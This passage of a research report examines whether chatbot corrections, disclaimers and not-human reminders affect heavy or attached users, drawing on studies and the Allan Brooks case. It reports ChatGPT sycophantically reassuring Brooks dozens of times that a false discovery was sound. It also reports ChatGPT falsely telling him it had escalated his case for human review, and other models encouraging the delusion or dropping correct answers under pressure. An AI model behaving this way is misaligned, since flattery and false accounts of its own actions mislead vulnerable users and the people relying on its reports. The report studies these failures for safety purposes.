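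Ashktorab and colleagues asked which apology people preferred, but did not test whether any apology restored trust. In every conversation, the chatbot then gave a satisfactory answer and the user thanked it, whereas real users often receive an apology followed by another mistake.

### How Allan Brooks changed his mind

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which republishes a New York Times investigation, describes 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for things like recipes and advice on his divorce, and had grown to trust it because it always seemed right. He named it Lawrence and came to see it as a companion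 and lab partner.

Brooks never stopped having doubts, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He was open to correction, but ChatGPT was the source of the error, and it reassured him each time.

At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks also wrote to security professionals and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. Still bothered by the silence, he asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and ChatGPT insisted, "The work is sound."

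Brooks then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini replied that the chance of the discovery being real was "approaching 0%". He confronted ChatGPT with this reply, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was not real.

An outside source therefore ended Brooks's delusion, and ChatGPT corrected itself only afterwards. This fits Sen and Lee's finding that people can accept an outsider's correction of a chatbot they like. But Brooks had sought a second opinion, from a product he already knew, after weeks in which almost no expert had answered him. An unsolicited newspaper article might not have persuaded him.

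Gemini also had the advantage of seeing Brooks's whole fantasy in one message, without the gradual build-up. When the reporters later gave Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, short extracts from the ChatGPT conversation to continue, both encouraged Brooks's beliefs much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined. Someone who wants a second opinion from a chatbot would do better to summarise the claim in a new conversation than to paste in the old one.

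Correcting a mistake about spinach helped Drew's reputation, but ChatGPT's admission did not save its reputation with Brooks. By then it had reassured him dozens of times, and the harm was serious. He felt betrayed, told ChatGPT it had "truly failed" in its purpose, and became an advocate for stronger safety measures. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures.

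More than attachment kept Brooks believing ChatGPT. It had told him that his ideas might be worth millions and that he needed to prevent a disaster. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, although Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. His story reached reporters because he recovered and wrote about it on Reddit. People who still believe what a chatbot told them have no recovery to describe, so published cases may make deeply engaged users look easier to correct than they are.

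### When ChatGPT promised to report itself

After the delusion broke, Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, it replied that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert and it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

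ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether the company's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next gave general advice about hallucinations. A support agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards" only after further messages.

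ChatGPT had admitted one falsehood and then stated another, about its own ability to put things right. A user who trusted it again after the admission might have waited for OpenAI to call. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

### Depending on an assistant to admit its faults

Research on misinformation in general gives some reason to want corrections to come from the assistant itself. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*. They found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and less well when people had heard the misinformation repeatedly or from a source they found credible. Both of these conditions are likely when a trusted chatbot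 repeats a mistake.

The correlation in Drew's group hints that this applies to attached users. If it does, those users depend on the assistant to admit its faults. Sen and Lee's averages make this dependence look less severe, since outsiders corrected the myth just as well. The dependence would be most dangerous for people like Brooks, who take their doubts back to the chatbot first.

An assistant can fail attached users by defending a mistake or by abandoning a correct answer. It may keep defending a mistake because, as Amanda Askell of Anthropic told the reporters, chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd. The strongly sycophantic chatbot that Naveed and Fain tested usually abandoned correct answers under pressure, and a user who took every such reversal for honesty would end up believing something false.

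Even a true correction can lead users to trust a chatbot more than they should. One participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Sen and Lee had planned both the myth and the correction, so Drew had not learned anything. Half of the health statements they asked participants to rate were false, so the other two groups' lower trust may have been more justified. A chatbot that did find and report its own mistakes would deserve more trust, since its users would not have to catch every mistake themselves. But users can't tell from a few corrections how many errors a chatbot has left uncorrected.

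Sen and Lee advise designers to have social chatbots correct their own mistakes, and to build rapport first so that users take the corrections seriously. The same advice would help a company keep its customers' trust without making its product more accurate. Rapport would also make it easier for the chatbot to mislead people about faults it did not admit.

A company could reduce this risk by having a separate system find the errors and using the chatbot only to deliver the correction. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks while ChatGPT kept reassuring him. A chatbot could tell the user that a separate check had found a problem, explain it, and link to an outside source. Sen and Lee did not test this combination, so it is unclear whether it would persuade attached users as well as a correction that seemed to be the chatbot's own.

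Until companies build something of this kind, how well users are protected depends partly on which model they use. In April 2026, 404 Media reported on researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London who had five models talk to a simulated user with delusions. Some models responded more safely than others, but a user attached to one of the riskier ones may not want to switch.

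## Whether warnings change what heavy and attached users do

Unlike a correction, a warning has to work before the user knows whether an answer is wrong. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together, and the small print reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." For the warning to help, the user has to notice it, believe it, accept that it applies to their question, and act on it, for example by calling a pharmacist.

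All four explanations of users' resistance can account for someone who never makes that call, but they place the failure at different steps.

| Explanation | Step at which the warning is most likely to fail | What the user might think |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Believing it | "People who say that don't know how to use it." |
| Friendship | Acting on it | "It gets things wrong, but so does everyone." |
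| Misplaced trust | Noticing it, or applying it to the answer on the screen | "This answer looks fine." |
| Reasonable weighing | Applying it to oneself | "I've checked it on this kind of question." |

These are predictions, and they overlap. Someone who treats the assistant as a friend may also refuse to believe the warning. But anyone designing a warning still needs to know at which step it fails, because larger print might help a user who overlooks the notice out of habit but would not help one who has read it and disagrees.

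### Tests of general disclaimers

Researchers seldom measure suspicion, checking and reliance separately. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping and medical decisions. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined whether people suspected that an answer needed checking, and six examined whether they checked it. General warnings are among the easiest safeguards for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review.

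One of the 18 was a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In it, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. They switched 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent warning and 15.3% when it did not.

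Students in both groups took little notice of ChatGPT's advice, so the warning may have had little trust to reduce. The results are also imprecise, and are consistent with the warning halving the odds of a student switching or more than doubling them. The researchers made every case ambiguous, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other measures. They recruited 400 American adults to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

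The first group saw the plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third saw it with highlights on words the model had generated with less certainty. The fourth read an argument that only implied an answer, so they had to work out what it was. The table covers the logic questions on which participants had initially disagreed with the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
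|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. With it, they were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times with plain advice. This result is encouraging but fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance, the researchers had made several comparisons, and no version significantly improved this ability on the jars.

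Participants had also worked on each question before seeing any advice, whereas many people ask ChatGPT first. The participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it. That would make it least useful for heavy users.

A disclaimer could even backfire. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that some people read it as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more. One respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The argument is plausible, since one of Sen and Lee's participants had a similar reaction to a chatbot that corrected itself.

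However, Todkar's evidence for it is thin. The claim rests on written comments from 52 participants, who rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, they gave an average of 3.40 out of 5 if it was in bold at the end and 3.12 if there was no disclaimer, so they evidently could not report its influence accurately. Todkar also did not compare trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, which would be necessary to support the claim.

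### A more detailed warning about health advice

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of a much fuller warning on 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual small print. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk, giving an example conversation and explaining what was wrong with it. They had to say how important each card was and whether they already knew about the risk, so they could hardly miss the warning.

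Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations. People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information than the comparison group (2.73 against 3.13 out of 5), but they were no more confident about deciding when to use one (3.85 against 3.97). Many wrote that people should verify important information, though they rarely said what they would verify or how.

Other comments suggest that some people believed the warning but did not apply it to themselves. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." Another thought the difference might be that they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT. A third was worried only about other users. Any of them could have been making excuses, but they could also have been right, since a paying user may well get a better model.

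The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They had no clear effect on emotional companionship, the only task for which participants preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards. This does not show that attachment made people resist the warning, because Zhou and colleagues did not measure attachment, and the alternative they offered was a search engine, which provides little companionship.

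### Whether heavy or attached users respond less

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the cards worked differently on people who used chatbots more often. They found no significant difference, either in trust or in confidence about when to use a chatbot. But the cards reduced trust most among people who scored lowest on a short test of how language models work. These people had also trusted chatbots most before seeing the cards.

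This study is the most direct evidence on heavy use, and it counts somewhat against the idea that heavy users ignore warnings. But with only 116 people in the comparison group, it could have missed a moderate difference. It measured what people said immediately afterwards, not whether they later checked an answer. Frequent use is also a poor measure of attachment.

Bo and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users thought ChatGPT's advice was slightly more accurate and helpful than other people did, but did not rely on it more. Because that finding combines all four versions of the advice, it does not show whether the disclaimer worked less well on frequent users.

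No known trial has measured people's attachment to a chatbot, given some of them a warning, and compared the warning's effect on more and less attached users. An average effect doesn't show how much attached users changed. If a warning reduces reliance by 10 percentage points on average, the reduction could be 10 points for everyone, or 11 points for the nine-tenths of people who are not attached and 1 point for the tenth who are. A trial of ordinary users would include too few attached people to distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to recruit attached users deliberately.

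### How often users question answers in real conversations

People in experiments on warnings know they are being studied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead analysed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, which users had made public or agreed to share. The study used a language model to classify what users wrote next. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that followed a claim or recommendation they could check.

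The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. Someone who looked up the answer elsewhere without saying so would count as accepting it. Someone who asked "Are you sure?" would count as checking, even though they had only asked the same chatbot. Allan Brooks did this, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. People may also be more likely to publish a conversation in which something went wrong.

Users did most of this questioning in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70% of those replies contained questions or objections. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). One possible reason is that mistakes in code are often easier to notice than poor judgement in a letter.

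Questioning one answer did not seem to make users much more likely to question the next. Users who had just questioned an answer did question the next one far more often, but mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within the same conversation, estimates of the effect ranged from a decrease of 2.9 percentage points to an increase of 7.6, depending on the method.

Biswas and Lin also found that chatbots rarely gave links that would help a user act on a warning to "check important info". About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% gave a web address. The records may have lost some links, and the software that detected appeals to authority made many mistakes, but the gap is large.

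Users were slightly more likely to ask a chatbot for support when it expressed uncertainty, but the uncertainty may not have caused the difference. The analysis compared conversations rather than people, so it does not show whether heavy or attached users questioned the chatbot less.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some warnings address the user's bond with the chatbot, either by periodically reminding them that it is not human or by suggesting a break. The argument for repeating the reminder that it is not human is that people readily attribute a mind to anything that talks fluently, so a single notice at the start may not be enough. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, suggests that companion chatbots may need to give reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. Break reminders give users a chance to stop without requiring them to change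 their mind about the chatbot.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users that a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. Attached users generally know that they are talking to a machine, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder meant to weaken the attachment might therefore strengthen it.

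A reminder that a chatbot isn't human might also make a lonely person feel lonelier if the chatbot is their only source of support. The two researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message shows how serious the risk could be, but not that a reminder played any part in the death.

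Their first argument is stronger, since other research also describes people who grieve for a companion they know is artificial. Still, a well-timed reminder, such as one at two in the morning after hours of conversation, might have some effect, because having a fact pointed out is different from knowing it in general. Their warning about harm relies more on inference.

No known trial has tested how attached users respond to reminders that the AI is not human or reminders to take a break. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence, how best to word them and when a chatbot should withhold them, according to Michigan State University (2026). Researchers could repeat Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, randomly give users of the warmer AI a not-human reminder, a break reminder or neither, and compare the groups' distress, attachment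 and time spent talking.

### What the law requires

California has legislated without such a trial. Its Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI. By default, it must also remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of a continuing interaction, according to the bill text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

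The operator must publish its procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for minors.

An earlier version of the bill would have required reminding every user that the AI is not human, at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final version, no reminder is required for adults whose companion is obviously artificial. Most of the attached adults whom researchers have studied are in this group. The change spares them the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, but it also means the law does little about adults' attachment.

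Three hours is also a long time between reminders. Manoli and colleagues counted anyone who talked to a chatbot for more than three hours a week as a heavy user. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks. A reminder every three hours could have reached him four times a day, but California's rule would not have covered him even if he had lived there, because he was an adult.

The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee reports that New York has also adopted a reminder requirement. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Under these rules, users learn what they are talking to but not how often it is wrong. China's July 2026 rules also restrict how the chatbot may behave, so they depend less on users heeding a warning.

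### Alternatives to a general warning

Of the ways to change how much people rely on an assistant, showing them its errors has the best evidence. Jones and colleagues tested this with an AI that had always been wrong, and people who had learned the correct answers followed it less than half as often as people who had not. The participants were new to the AI, so long-term users might respond less. The errors should probably come from the user's own conversations, because participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could dismiss examples from an AI that seemed worse than their own. Showing errors works only where someone knows the right answer.

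Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones, though mostly at changing opinions. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about AI risks in general, even though both used examples about health. Blanchard and colleagues also cite research in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three areas.

Links to sources can help with the last step by making an answer easier to check. According to the review, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in a large experiment that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

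Friction, meaning extra effort before someone can act on an answer, reduces reliance on bad advice but can also put people off good advice. When Bo and colleagues' participants had to finish the calculation for the jars themselves, the share who moved their estimate towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%.

Who has to do the extra work also matters. Bo and colleagues gave it to people who wanted to use the advice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, rejecting a suggestion took extra work, and participants accepted more wrong suggestions. Making chatbot users fill in a form to report an error might have the same effect.

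Friction may suit attached users because it doesn't require them to think less of the assistant. A health app could ask for a pharmacist's confirmation before changing a medication schedule, and the user could still chat with it every evening. But nobody appears to have tested this on strongly attached users.

Messages that respect the user's choice have the least direct evidence. Reactance is a reason to expect "Here is how to check this answer" to work better than "Do not rely on this chatbot". Lai's GPT-4o posts fit that idea, but they were about the removal of a model, not the wording of a warning. Researchers could tell attached users the same error rate in both styles and record how many check the next answer. They could also give half of each group a self-affirmation task to see whether any remaining resistance comes from a threat to self-image.
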